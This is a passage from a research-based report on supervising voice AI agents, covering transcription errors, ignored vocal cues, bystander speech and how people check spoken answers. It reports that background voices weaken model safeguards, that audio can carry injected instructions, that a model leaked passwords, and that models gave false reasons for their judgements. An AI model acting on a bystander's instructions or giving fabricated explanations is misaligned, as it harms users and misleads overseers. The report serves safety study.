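Goedecke also asks whether the fast model will be smart enough to delegate the right tasks at the right time. This is the more important objection for supervision, because tests may overstate how well a model delegates. Benchmark questions tend to be obviously hard, whereas the traveller's question "Does that include a suitcase?" sounds easy. A voice model might answer it from what airlines usually do, even when this ticket's fare rules are different, and sound as confident as if it had checked them.

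Thinking Machines may be right that people contribute more of their judgement in live conversation, but it also has to reach the model doing the work. Suppose the traveller changes her return from Friday to Thursday while the agent is searching. Thinking Machines says its two models share their context, which should help the correction get through. With GPT-Live, OpenAI tells developers to update the active task themselves and ignore any results from the old request. If a developer doesn't update the task, the background model can book Friday even though the voice model has confirmed Thursday.

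## How often do voice systems mistake what a person means?

In the last example, the system understood the traveller's change of date, but the change never reached the model doing the booking. A voice system can also misunderstand her from the start. It may get her words wrong, or get them right but ignore how she said them, treating a reluctant "book it" the same as a cheerful one. It may also act on what someone else nearby says, or on a remark she made to a friend. A perfect transcript rules out only the first of these errors.

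### Wrong words

The usual measure of transcription accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the speaker said. The traveller's instruction ("Find me a refundable flight to Lisbon, out on the fifteenth and back on the seventeenth, sorry, the eighteenth, and book it") has 22 words, so one mistake gives a rate of 4.5%. The rate is the same whether the software drops "and" or "refundable", though only dropping "refundable" could cost her 400 euros.

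Voice systems have long misunderstood some speakers more often than others. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial speech recognisers on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers, and found average error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, which suggests that the software had trouble with the sound of the speech rather than its vocabulary or grammar. According to Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers*, the recognisers got at least half the words wrong in over 20% of Black speakers' samples, compared with fewer than 2% of white speakers'. In *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (2021), Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues found that such failures left African American users feeling "othered".

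Recent systems do much better on clear speech, but less well in other conditions. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested dictation software. In *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026), who work for the voice-AI company Hume AI, compared recognisers across accents and background sounds. *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) tested freely available models on one accent. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

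| Speech | Systems | Word error rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet English | Most of 13 dictation set-ups | 3.9–9.5% | *Beyond Word Error Rate* |
| Whispered English | GPT-Live; Zoom | 8.8%; 34.7% | *Beyond Word Error Rate* |
| Native English | Ten best recognisers | 4.4–7.0% | Ayllon and colleagues |
| Second-language English | Ten best recognisers | 6.6–13.0% | Ayllon and colleagues |
| English with background noise | Ten best recognisers | 12.5–19.5% | Ayllon and colleagues |
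| Nepali-accented English | Two large open models | about 38% | *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset* |
| English speakers with aphasia | Six commercial services, in 2023 | 12–17% | Mei and colleagues |

GPT-Live's word error rate on quiet English was 7.3%. Errors matter most when a developer connects a separate agent, because that agent works from the transcript. If every word had an independent 7.3% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in "refundable", "Lisbon", "fifteenth", "sorry" and "eighteenth" would be about 32%. This is only a rough guide, since real errors cluster and a language model can repair some of them from context. It can probably correct "Lisburn" to "Lisbon" if the rest of the conversation is about Portugal, but the sentence contains no clue that "sixteenth" should be "fifteenth".

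Nearly all of Zoom's errors on whispered speech were missing words. These are hard to spot, because "find me a refundable flight to Lisbon" still makes sense without "refundable". Based on this sample, Zoom's disadvantage could be anywhere from 10 to 52 percentage points. But the condition is realistic, because people lower their voices when they talk to a phone on a train.

Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, found little sign in 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 that larger models close the accent gap without special effort. In each of eight sets of recordings, they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 points, for Irish English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese-accented English. It shrank significantly in only two sets, and in one of those it has widened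 again with recent releases. Some new systems were far worse than older ones. On one set, the error rate of Meta's MMS model on a minority accent was 65 points higher than that of an earlier OpenAI model. Developers might not notice such a decline, because only 12 of the 61 evaluations they reported for these systems covered accents at all.

These gaps are larger than the ones in the table, mainly because Metzger and colleagues looked at the worst accent in each set and included weak systems. Ayllon and colleagues averaged over broad groups of speakers, and the table lists only their ten best systems. An average for second-language speakers can hide a very high error rate for some of them. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026), which covers 14 English accents, also found a large gap between the best and worst accents, even in models with good averages. The Nepali figure needs more caution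 because the 2–3% error rates for the same models on a standard test come from different recordings, so accent may not explain the whole difference.

Even the low error rates reported for clear speech may understate how often the systems make mistakes. Ayllon and colleagues found signs that some recognisers had partly memorised a public test. The recognisers reproduced its reference transcripts even when these were wrong or when part of the audio was missing.

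The transcription error rate was 6 to 10 percentage points higher for people with aphasia than for a comparison group, and it reached 30.5% for the most severe type of aphasia. Mei and colleagues collected these transcripts in October 2023, so current services may do better. Aphasia often impairs writing and typing too, so some of the people who most need a voice interface are among those whose speech is transcribed least accurately.

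### Words nobody said

Most transcription errors resemble what the speaker said, but some recognisers also invent whole sentences. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings of people with and without aphasia through OpenAI's Whisper. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", and Whisper added instructions for softening butter in a mixing bowl. Whisper invented text in 1.4% of the transcripts. The researchers judged 38% of these inventions harmful because they included violence, made-up names or illnesses, or false signs of authority such as a link to a government website.

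Whisper invented text in 1.7% of recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of recordings of other people. This was more common in recordings with long silences, and people with aphasia pause more. Other people also pause, for example to check a calendar. By December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 of the 187 recordings that had reliably caused the problem still did. Koenecke and colleagues ran the same 187 recordings through five other companies' services and found no comparable inventions, but they had picked those recordings because Whisper failed on them.

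An invented sentence is more dangerous to an agent than a garbled one. If a garbled instruction makes no sense, the agent is likely to ask about it, but an invented one tends to be fluent, so the agent has no obvious reason to doubt it.

### The right words with the delivery ignored

Even with a perfect transcript, a voice system can miss vocal delivery, which is everything a voice conveys beyond the words, such as tone, pace, hesitation and emotion. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) tested four commercial speech-to-speech systems. Two came from Alibaba (Qwen3.5 Omni Flash and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus), one from Google (Gemini 3.1 Flash Live) and one from OpenAI (GPT Realtime 2). The study left out cascaded systems, which pass only the words to the language model.

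The researchers wrote three phone calls in which the words point to one action and the delivery to the opposite one. In the first, an emergency dispatcher returns a dropped call, and the caller cries while insisting that everything is fine. In the second, a bank officer checks an $8,400 transfer, and the customer authorises it in a frightened voice. In the third, a recruiter asks for help at a food drive, and the person agrees sarcastically. Each system tested played the dispatcher, officer or recruiter. A language model wrote the caller's lines without naming the emotion, and speech software read them with the chosen delivery. Each system handled each call five times, and then five more times with a calm or sincere caller.

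With the ordinary instructions, the systems acted on the words alone almost every time. All four ended the call with the crying caller in every run, just as they did with the calm caller. They approved the frightened customer's transfer in 19 of 20 runs and signed up the sarcastic volunteer in all 20.

Bartelds and colleagues then added one of two instructions. The mild one was to pay attention to how the caller sounded. The strong one added that the system should not act on the words alone if the tone suggested distress, pressure or insincerity. The table shows in how many of 20 runs the systems acted on how the caller sounded, with the four systems combined.

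| Call | Ordinary instructions | Mild version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crying caller: kept the line open | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Frightened customer: did not approve | 1 | 4 | 15 |
| Sarcastic volunteer: declined to enrol | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Three of the four systems made these mistakes even though they could detect the emotion. When the researchers played the caller's opening words and asked directly whether the speaker sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic, GPT Realtime 2 and Gemini usually answered correctly, and Omni Plus always did. A text model that saw only the words rarely gave those labels, so the three systems must have used the sound of the voice. The fourth system, Omni Flash, called the calm customer frightened in all 20 trials and called the sincere volunteer sarcastic more often than the sarcastic one.

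Bartelds and colleagues summarise two possible causes from other research. Developers usually build these systems on text models, which may still rely more on words than on tone of voice after training on audio. The part of the model that encodes sound may also lose vocal detail before the language model can use it. Lost detail can't fully explain why a system approves a transfer from a customer it would describe as frightened if asked. But the experiment didn't look inside the models, so it can't establish the cause.

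The systems also gave false reasons for some judgements. When speakers with various accents read a passage about Italy, Japan or the Netherlands, three of the four systems mostly named the country in the passage as the source of the accent. As evidence, they cited features of pronunciation that weren't in the recording. A user who asks a voice system why it thinks she sounds hesitant shouldn't rely much on its explanation.

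The rates for individual systems are imprecise because each had only five runs. A system that kept the line open for 40% of crying callers would still hang up on all five about 8% of the time. Luck is an unlikely explanation for the overall result, though, because four systems agreed. All the speech was synthetic. Five human listeners confirmed that the intended emotions were audible, but a commenter on Language Log's *"Voice AI" is really Text AI with a voice overlay* (2026) wondered how well AI can tell spontaneous speech from acting. The study also didn't ask people to make the same decisions. Some bank officers might approve the frightened customer's transfer too, especially if they were told, as the systems were, that the call was the only way to verify it.

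The study did not test GPT-Live, which came out the following month. Like the systems tested, GPT-Live receives the sound of the traveller's voice, but the study shows that a model can receive a cue, and even recognise it, without acting on it.

The worst part for a supervisor is that this failure leaves no sign in a transcript. If the bank reviews the call, the record shows a customer who clearly authorised the payment.

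### Harmless words in a dangerous situation

A system might miss a warning sign in someone's voice because it lacks the knowledge that the situation calls for caution, or because it fails to apply that knowledge. In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to separate these explanations by testing two kinds of risk. In some tests the words are harmful, and the model gets the same request as text and as speech. In others the words are harmless, and only the sound makes an ordinary answer inappropriate, as when a child asks how to change a ceiling light bulb or someone with slurred speech asks how to start a car and drive away.

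Attempts to trick the models into harmful answers worked better in text than in speech, and the models tended to write longer and more detailed replies in text. But in tests with passwords and other personal data, Google's Gemini-3-Pro leaked the information in 78% of cases with clear audio, compared with 24% of text cases.

The models did much worse when only the sound of a request suggested danger. OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio gave a direct answer to every request in a child's voice and to 95% of those in slurred speech. Gemini-3-Pro did best on slurred speech, warning or refusing in 76% of cases, but it warned or refused in only 16% of cases where the speaker sounded agitated, such as when asking how to use a freshly sharpened knife.

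When the researchers described the same cue in writing ("The speaker is a child"), the safest of three text models warned or refused in 92.5% of the child cases and in all of the slurred-speech cases. This suggests that the models have learned what caution requires but don't apply it to spoken cues. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap somewhat, because it uses only the safest text model's score and because a written label draws attention to the cue. But separate tests showed that most models recognised the cues, especially children's voices, much more often than they acted on them, which agrees with what Bartelds and colleagues found in different models on different tasks.

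Most of this speech was synthetic too, with deliberately obvious cues. Wang and colleagues expect models to perform worse on the subtler cues of real conversation.

### Should systems act on tone?

Since the systems can often detect fear, one remedy is to make them act on it, and the bank call gives some support for this. Under the strong instruction, the four systems held back 15 of the 20 frightened transfers and only four of the 20 calm ones. The mild instruction was less useful. Under it, GPT Realtime 2 escalated three of five frightened transfers and three of five calm ones, so the instruction made the system more cautious without making it respond to fear.

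False alarms are a serious problem even with the strong instruction. Suppose a bank checks 10,000 transfers, and ten of the customers are frightened because someone is forcing them to pay. At the rates in this experiment, the system would stop seven or eight of those ten transfers. It would also stop about 2,000 of the others, so only about one in 270 stopped transfers would involve coercion. A bank might accept that rate if stopping a transfer meant asking the customer one more question, but not if it meant freezing the account.

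The rates would also vary between people, because emotion doesn't sound the same in everyone. Some people sound anxious whenever they talk to a bank, and others keep their voices level when they are frightened. The human listeners in the study heard distress, fear or sarcasm in four of their 15 judgements of clips meant to sound neutral. Psychologists have found that people recognise emotion in voices from other cultures better than chance, but less accurately than in voices from their own.

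An AI system can inherit the same limits from the people who judge it. To rate how well voice agents respond to a caller's tone, Ayllon and colleagues recruited people in the United States, Britain and Canada whose main language was English, which was sensible for a test in English. But a system tuned to those ratings would learn how reluctance sounds to those listeners, and it might misjudge a Nepali or Nigerian caller. The experiment by Bartelds and colleagues can't show how large this problem is, since it tested emotion detection with only six opening clips.

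Attending to the voice could also make a system less fair. Wang and colleagues played models two speakers who gave identical accounts of themselves and asked questions such as which speaker was more competent. The fair answer was that there was no basis for choosing, but Gemini-3-Pro said so in only 4% of these English cases and GPT-4o-Audio in 21%. Several models leaned significantly towards common stereotypes. A system that a bank has told to listen for "pressure" might therefore respond partly to a customer's accent or sex.

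Acting on a speaker's tone is much easier to justify when the action is mild. If a traveller sounds hesitant when she says "book it", the system has good reason to read the instruction back and wait for her to confirm it, but not enough reason to cancel her trip. If it has misread her tone, the read-back delays her by only a few seconds.

### The wrong speaker obeyed

The traveller is in a café with a colleague, who says, "Just get the cheapest one." A person at the table would know whose trip it was, but the microphone picks up both voices, and the system has to work out whose instructions to follow.

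Current voice models are not good at working out what a person means. Wang and colleagues mixed an ordinary request from one speaker with an unsafe request from another in the background. Among the recordings that led a model to give an unsafe answer, the same model would have handled the background request safely on its own in 47% to 78% of cases, depending on the model. In those cases, mixing the voices weakened a safeguard that otherwise worked. These percentages are shares of the failures rather than of all the recordings, so they don't give the chance that a bystander's request will succeed.

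They also tested whether models would keep one speaker's secret from the other people in a conversation. Most of the freely available models did about as well as chance. In earlier work that Bartelds and colleagues cite, models that had to identify who said what in a dialogue did little better than software given only a transcript. A system that can't keep track of who is speaking can't reliably obey only one person, and teaching it to recognise the traveller's voice would create privacy risks.

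Any audio that reaches the microphone can carry instructions the user did not give, whether it comes from a television, a loudspeaker or a video on the user's own phone.

### Speech not addressed to the machine

The traveller may also tell a friend, "I should just book it," while the system is listening. Even if the system identifies the words and the speaker correctly, she isn't giving it an instruction.

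Smart speakers deal with this through an activation gate, which means they ignore input until a person does something deliberate, usually saying a keyword such as "Alexa". A small program listens constantly for the keyword, and it can respond to a similar word in conversation or on television. Developers can make it stricter, but then it will miss more real requests. Even a very low error rate adds up. If the program wrongly responded to one second of speech in 100,000, a household with four hours of talk and television a day would set it off by accident about once a week.

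Most accidental activations are at worst an interruption. In 2018, however, an Amazon Echo in Portland, Oregon, recorded a couple's conversation and sent it to one of their contacts. Amazon said the device mistook a word in the background for "Alexa", and later talk for a request to send a message. It asked aloud who should receive the message and interpreted more of the conversation as a name. It then asked for confirmation and mistook something else the couple said for "right". Asking for confirmation doesn't prevent such errors when people don't know that the device is talking to them.

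A live voice conversation has less protection against picking up speech meant for someone else, because the system listens for as long as the session lasts. A full-duplex model has to determine, moment by moment, whether the traveller is talking to it, to a friend or to a waiter. Pressing a button for each instruction would solve most of this problem, but it would give up the natural conversation the design was meant to provide.

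An open microphone also picks up long stretches without speech, and some recognisers turn these into text. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a test in which Whisper's large-v3 model wrote something for 40.3% of recordings without speech. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) measured a rate of 86.9% on a different set of recordings and cut it to 27.3% by adjusting the model's internal activity. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) found that three newer recognisers also wrote text for 25% to 29% of files containing only noise, compared with 4.5% for the model the paper proposes.

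These tests use only non-speech audio, so their rates are far higher than a user would meet in ordinary conversation. Much of the invented text is harmless, such as a stray "thank you". But a system waiting for the traveller to approve a payment might take an invented "okay" as her answer. A voice activity detector in front of the recogniser should remove much of the noise, though it won't remove the conversation at the next table.

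## Do people check spoken answers less carefully than written ones?

Most experiments that compare voice with text measure how far people believe an answer, and very few record whether anyone checked it. Suppose a voice agent books a non-refundable fare but tells the traveller it can be refunded. She might believe this, doubt it but accept the booking anyway, or look up the airline's fare rules. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). Their review found a similar gap in research on AI advice, where nearly all studies measure reliance and few measure the other two directly.

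### Belief in false answers

*Is Hearing Really Believing?* (Gaiser and Utz, 2024) reports two experiments with 399 and 398 people living in Germany. Some participants read short answers from an invented search engine, and the others heard the same text in recordings made with Amazon's Alexa. Each person rated how authentic, believable and accurate six answers seemed, on a scale from 1 to 7. Three of the answers contained false information, such as advice to feed a wolf.

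| Average credibility rating | Read | Heard |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers, first experiment | 5.79 | 5.79 |
| False answers, first experiment | 5.16 | 5.48 |
| Accurate answers, second experiment | 5.84 | 5.94 |
| False answers, second experiment | 5.24 | 5.56 |

Participants believed false answers more when they heard them than when they read them, while the format made little difference to accurate ones. The effect on false answers is small, a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen listener would rate a false answer higher than a randomly chosen reader would about 57% of the time. The readers were not very vigilant either, rating false answers above 5 out of 7.

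*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) compared three formats in two experiments with 1,222 people in total. Participants read an encyclopedia page, watched a chatbot type out its answer, or listened to a voice assistant. Half the answers contained errors, some of which were contradictions that a person could catch without knowing the subject. In an example from the University of Tübingen's *Hearing or Reading*, an answer about appendicitis lists the most common symptoms and then claims that about 80% of patients don't have the typical symptoms.

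In both experiments, people were worse at telling accurate answers from flawed ones when they listened than when they read the static page. The results for the typed chatbot were less consistent. In the first experiment, people did significantly better with it than with the voice assistant, and in the second, they did significantly worse with it than with the static page. Some of the apparent effect of voice may therefore come from the conversational format, which both assistants use. This matters because the usual alternative to a voice agent is a text chatbot rather than a static page.

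Participants said they trusted online encyclopedias more than either kind of assistant, but they found the same claims more credible when an assistant delivered them. So someone who says she doesn't trust voice assistants may still believe what one tells her about a fare.

### Noticing that something is wrong

A credibility rating doesn't show whether a person found the error. Geipel and Keysar (2023), in *Listening Speaks to Our Intuition While Reading Promotes Analytic Thought*, tested error detection more directly, though with human speakers. They gave 89 Americans 30 trivia questions, half in writing and half aloud, and warned them that some might be flawed. One asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, but the Bible says it was Noah. Participants caught 53% of the flawed questions when they read them and 43% when they heard them. They scored about 80% on ordinary questions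 in both formats, so trouble hearing or understanding the speech probably doesn't explain the gap.

The researchers found the same gap in a second experiment, in which 353 people answered riddles that have a tempting wrong answer. For example, a runner who overtakes the person in second place is now second, but many people say first. Readers solved 35% of the riddles and listeners solved 25%, but the two groups did almost equally well on easier questions.

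Suppose the traveller's agent gets one booking in 20 wrong, each mistake costs 400 euros, and she catches mistakes at the same rates as the people in the trivia experiment. Over 100 bookings, she would miss an average of 2.35 of the five mistakes if she read the details, losing 940 euros, and 2.85 if she listened, losing 1,140 euros. Listening would add two euros a booking, but most of her losses would happen either way. Fares aren't trick questions, so the real figures could be quite different. Still, switching from voice to text would not by itself make her a reliable checker.

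### Looking the answer up

Anderl and colleagues also asked participants whether they had looked anything up online. In the first experiment, only 44 of 600 said they had, and the share did not differ significantly between formats. This is the closest these experiments come to measuring whether people check answers, and it does not support the idea that they check spoken ones less. But with so few people checking, the experiment could easily have missed a sizeable difference. Participants also had little reason to check, because they had no money or travel plans at stake.

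IWM's *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), a summary of Gaiser's doctoral research by the institute where she did it, reports that smart-speaker users rarely question the answers they get. Gaiser thinks interactive tools for checking answers could help if people use them.

Research on text chatbots suggests that many people won't check the answers they get. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people a typed chatbot that answered half its questions wrongly, and used a browser extension to record which other sites they visited. Some participants always checked and others never did, and this depended more on their existing attitudes, such as trust in chatbots, than on the answer itself. Participants also agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot wrote in a warm style. The experiment involved no speech, so it provides no evidence on whether people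 check spoken answers less, or whether a warm tone of voice would have the same effect.

### Why might listeners miss more?

Psychologists have found that people tend to believe information that is easy to take in, so a smooth voice might make a false answer more convincing. However, ease of listening doesn't explain Anderl and colleagues' results. Their participants found the spoken answers slightly harder to follow than the written ones, which should have made the spoken answers less credible, since people who found an answer easy to follow also tended to believe it. Ease of listening might matter more with the more natural voices of newer systems.

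A voice can also sound confident. People who are unsure of an answer tend to hesitate or let their pitch rise at the end, and listeners use these cues to judge how much the speaker knows. A synthetic voice can read an invented refund rule as smoothly as a real one, so the same cues may mislead. In *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, a paper on teaching people to use AI, Komissarov (2026) reports that students often took an AI system's confident delivery as a sign of reliability. This was an informal observation from his teaching, which included a course with an AI voice as co-instructor. None of the voice-and-text experiments described here varied how confident the voice sounded, so they can't show how much a confident tone contributes.

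The evidence that Blanchard and colleagues review, which comes from written answers, suggests that making an answer easier to check helps people more than having the system hedge when it is unsure. Source citations reduced reliance on wrong answers fairly consistently, while general warnings that AI can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects. In a spoken hedge, the words and the delivery can also conflict. If a voice says "I think it's refundable" in the tone of someone reading out a rule, the traveller may respond to the tone.

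Spoken answers often omit their sources, and Gaiser and Utz tested how this affects trust. They attributed each answer to a reputable website or a less credible one, or gave no source. In the first experiment, readers trusted unsourced answers about as little as those from a weak source, but listeners trusted them as much as those from a reputable one. In the second experiment, listeners did the same, but readers didn't mark unsourced answers down much either, and the difference between the formats was not significant. Listeners did give lower ratings when they heard the name of a weak source. An agent that names a poor source therefore gives the traveller useful information, and she might not notice if it were left out.

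Two text-only studies suggest that how well people check an answer also depends on the kind of evidence they are given. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers using the full document, relevant passages retrieved from it, or an AI-written explanation. They checked about as well with the passages as with the full document, and faster. The explanations also saved time, but people relied on them too much and became less accurate. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a display that linked each claim in an answer to its evidence. The 26 participants trusted the language model less when they used the display, but their reliance on the model did not change significantly. An explanation is probably the easiest of these aids to deliver by voice, since the user only has to ask "why?", but it may be the least useful for catching mistakes.

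Listeners also can't look back at what they have just heard. In an experiment with 386 people, Geipel and Keysar tested whether rereading explained their results. They showed one group the written riddles a phrase at a time, with no way to return to an earlier phrase. If rereading were the whole explanation, this group should have lost the readers' advantage. Geipel and Keysar describe the effect as robust across all five of their experiments, which counts against that explanation. Their trivia questions were also only one sentence long, so they were easy to remember. Rereading probably matters more in a long report, such as a full log of the agent's work.

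Finally, people may hesitate to interrupt a conversation to question what they hear. They normally assume that the other person is trying to be truthful, and Anderl and colleagues suggest that they assume the same of conversational machines. But participants in these experiments listened to recordings or watched videos of someone else's exchange, so they had no conversation to interrupt. Anderl and colleagues expect a conversational style to have a stronger effect in live use. That is plausible, especially if people treat the voice as a social partner, but live users can also ask follow-up questions, which might help them catch more mistakes.

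### Does voice make people think fast?

Komissarov argues that voice moves people towards fast, automatic thinking, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 1, and away from the slower, more deliberate System 2. He relies partly on research showing that people monitor themselves less when they speak than when they write. That is a reason to worry about the instructions the traveller gives, but it doesn't show how carefully she judges the answers she hears. Komissarov's own evidence comes from teaching, including a course with 57 students, and he acknowledges that he did not compare voice-based teaching with a matched text version.

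Geipel and Keysar provide better evidence. People in their experiments gave the tempting wrong answer to 49% of the flawed trivia questions when they heard them and 37% when they read them. The researchers infer that speech encourages intuitive thinking and writing encourages analysis. But the experiments measured people's answers, not their effort, so listeners could have thought just as hard and still failed more often. Anderl and colleagues' participants reported about the same mental effort in every format, although people aren't always good at judging their own effort. Gaiser and Utz cite an experiment in which people processed information less with a text-based assistant than with a voice-based one, the opposite of what we would expect if speech encouraged intuitive thinking.

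In the trivia experiment, the gap between reading and listening appeared only among people who heard their questions first. Geipel and Keysar suggest that those who read first stayed in an analytic frame of mind when they began to listen. Practice could also explain the pattern. If people became better at spotting trick questions by the second half, those who read first would have had that advantage when they listened, which would offset the disadvantage of hearing the questions. In later experiments, Geipel and Keysar avoided this problem by giving each person only one format, and they still found a gap.

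The evidence supports the idea that people make more of certain mistakes when they listen than when they read, but it doesn't yet show that this happens because they think faster. The right remedy depends on the cause. A pause before the traveller approves a payment might help if listeners are too hasty, but if they are missing information or forgetting it, she needs to see or hear the key facts again.

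Komissarov also suggests that a confident falsehood is more jarring from a voice that seemed socially competent than in text, so people who notice it may learn more from it and become more cautious afterwards. If so, voice users might over-trust a system at first and then correct their trust more sharply. He presents this as a hypothesis, and the effect would help only with mistakes that people notice.

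### Studies with different results

Not every study finds that voice is more convincing. Voorveld and Araujo, in *How Social Cues in Virtual Assistants Influence Concerns and Persuasion*, gave 180 people scenarios in which a virtual assistant made a recommendation. Participants found recommendations shown as text on a screen most persuasive, and those who heard one from a smart speaker were most concerned about security. Gaiser and Utz cite a study of messaging apps that found no significant difference in credibility between audio and text, and older research in which people rated written online news more favourably than audio or video versions.

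Other researchers have found that speech is more persuasive than writing. ScienceBlog reports studies by Mariadassou, Bechler and Levav in which spoken recommendations for products such as brownies, blenders and beer influenced people more than written ones. In Geipel, Hadjichristidis and colleagues' *Language modality influences risk perception*, 984 people across three experiments read or heard about the advantages and disadvantages of new technologies. People judged the technologies' risks and benefits more favorably when they heard the information than when they read it.

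These disagreements are mostly about persuasion, not catching mistakes. Someone who buys a beer because a voice recommended it hasn't necessarily overlooked anything. The experiments with planted errors are more relevant to supervision, and in them listeners consistently did somewhat worse than readers. However, these experiments aren't fully independent. Sonja Utz is an author of both sets of experiments on search answers, which share a method and several questions. Geipel and Keysar's experiments come from a different group, but they used human speakers and did not involve AI. None of these experiments used a live speech model such as GPT-Live, so the size of the effect with current systems is uncertain.

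### Checking without a screen

A sighted person who doubts a spoken answer can often look at a screen, but a blind person has to check in other ways. In *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied 11 blind people who used Be My AI, an app that describes photographs and answers questions about them. After a lab session, they used the app in their daily lives for ten days, and the researchers analysed 418 interactions.

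The app's responses were typically more than ten times as long as the participants' own messages. The median interaction lasted three turns, and the longest lasted 21. Some ran long because participants took several photographs to get a usable image or asked the app to clarify an ambiguous answer. Participants also tried to control what they heard, for example by asking for less detail or telling the app which object they cared about. Most interactions succeeded, but some failed because the photograph lacked the necessary information or the model made an error.

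A person can check the model's answer by taking a new photograph or by asking again about the same one. A new photograph gives the model new evidence, so it may correct an error caused by glare or a label that was out of frame. If the person asks again about the same photograph, the model may repeat its mistake. In either case, the person still depends on the model's description. Participants wanted ways to verify answers when the stakes were high, and Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues cite earlier studies in which blind users developed their own verification strategies.

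These long exchanges show that people don't always accept the first answer they hear when they have no screen to check. But the participants had practised customising the app's responses in the lab, and the researchers had asked them to experiment and submit at least 25 interactions, so ordinary users may be less persistent. The study also had no planted errors and no comparison group, so it can't show how many mistakes the participants missed.

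The traveller faces a similar problem when she has only her earbuds, because asking the agent a second question still relies on the system she wants to check. Asking it to fetch the airline's fare rules and read out the relevant sentence might at least lead it to correct a mistake. Calling the airline would take longer, but it is the only one of these checks that doesn't depend on the agent.

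## Does a human-sounding voice change what people take the machine to be?

The voice in the traveller's earbuds can sound warm, laugh at her jokes and murmur "mhmm" while she talks. She knows she is talking to a machine, but she may still assume it is more attentive or competent than it is, and supervise it as loosely as she would a capable human assistant.

### Does a voice suggest a mind?

In 2016 the psychologists Juliana Schroeder and Nicholas Epley reported experiments in which people guessed whether a human or a computer had composed a piece of text. Some participants read the words and others heard an actor speak them. The listeners were more likely to guess that a human had composed the words, whether or not one had. Neither a subtitled video of the speaker nor a reading without natural changes of pace and intonation had this effect. People therefore seem to infer a mind from how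 someone speaks, not just from the presence of a person or a voice.

Those participants didn't know who had composed the words, whereas the traveller knows she is using an AI system. In *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Waytz, Heafner and Epley studied people who, like her, knew they were dealing with a machine. They put 100 people in a driving simulator, where one group drove an ordinary car. A second group had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and an experimenter explained its features and described what was about to happen. The third group had the same car, but the researchers named it Iris, presented it as female, and played much the same script in a recorded human voice. On the second of two six-minute drives, another vehicle pulled out and hit them. The researchers had designed the crash to be almost unavoidable and clearly the other driver's fault.

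People in Iris, the self-driving car with a human-sounding voice, reacted more calmly to the crash than people in the plain self-driving car, judging by their heart rates and by how startled they looked on video. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the Iris group would be calmer than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 68% of the time. But the Iris group didn't report significantly more trust in the car.

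Waytz and colleagues count calmness as a behavioural measure of trust, but a voice might soothe people in a crash without making them trust the car. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the voice, because the car was given a name and gender along with it. Both self-driving groups heard a human speak, but the speech seemed to come from the car in only one of them. The result doesn't show over-trust either, since the car drove competently and the extra confidence may have been justified.

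People in both self-driving groups looked away from the simulator less than 3% of the time. The voice may have made people calmer, but there is no sign that it made them watch the road less, at least on a drive this short.

### Four weeks with a talking chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, long enough for people to become attached to a voice. The researchers gave each participant a ChatGPT account and asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day, and 981 people completed the trial. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice with a professional manner, or an engaging voice with more expressive tone and wording. They also randomly assigned people either to choose their own topics or to receive daily prompts on personal subjects,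 such as what they were grateful for, or on impersonal ones, such as the history of technology.

Questionnaires measured four outcomes: loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot (for example, distress when separated from it), and problematic use (compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's life).

The reported effect of voice changed between versions of the paper. In March 2025, the researchers reported that, after adjusting for time spent, both voices were associated with slightly less loneliness, dependence and problematic use than text. The abstract of their October 2025 revision reports no significant effects of text, neutral voice or engaging voice, though it still reports worse outcomes among people who chose to use the chatbot more. The revision is the better guide to what the trial found, but the differences were small even in the March analysis.

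| Outcome (scale) | Neutral voice compared with text | Engaging voice compared with text | Longer daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Contact with people (0–5) | – | +0.03 (not significant) | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.04 |

These are regression coefficients from the March analysis. The voice coefficients are probably in scale points, and if so, the largest is less than 3% of its scale's range.

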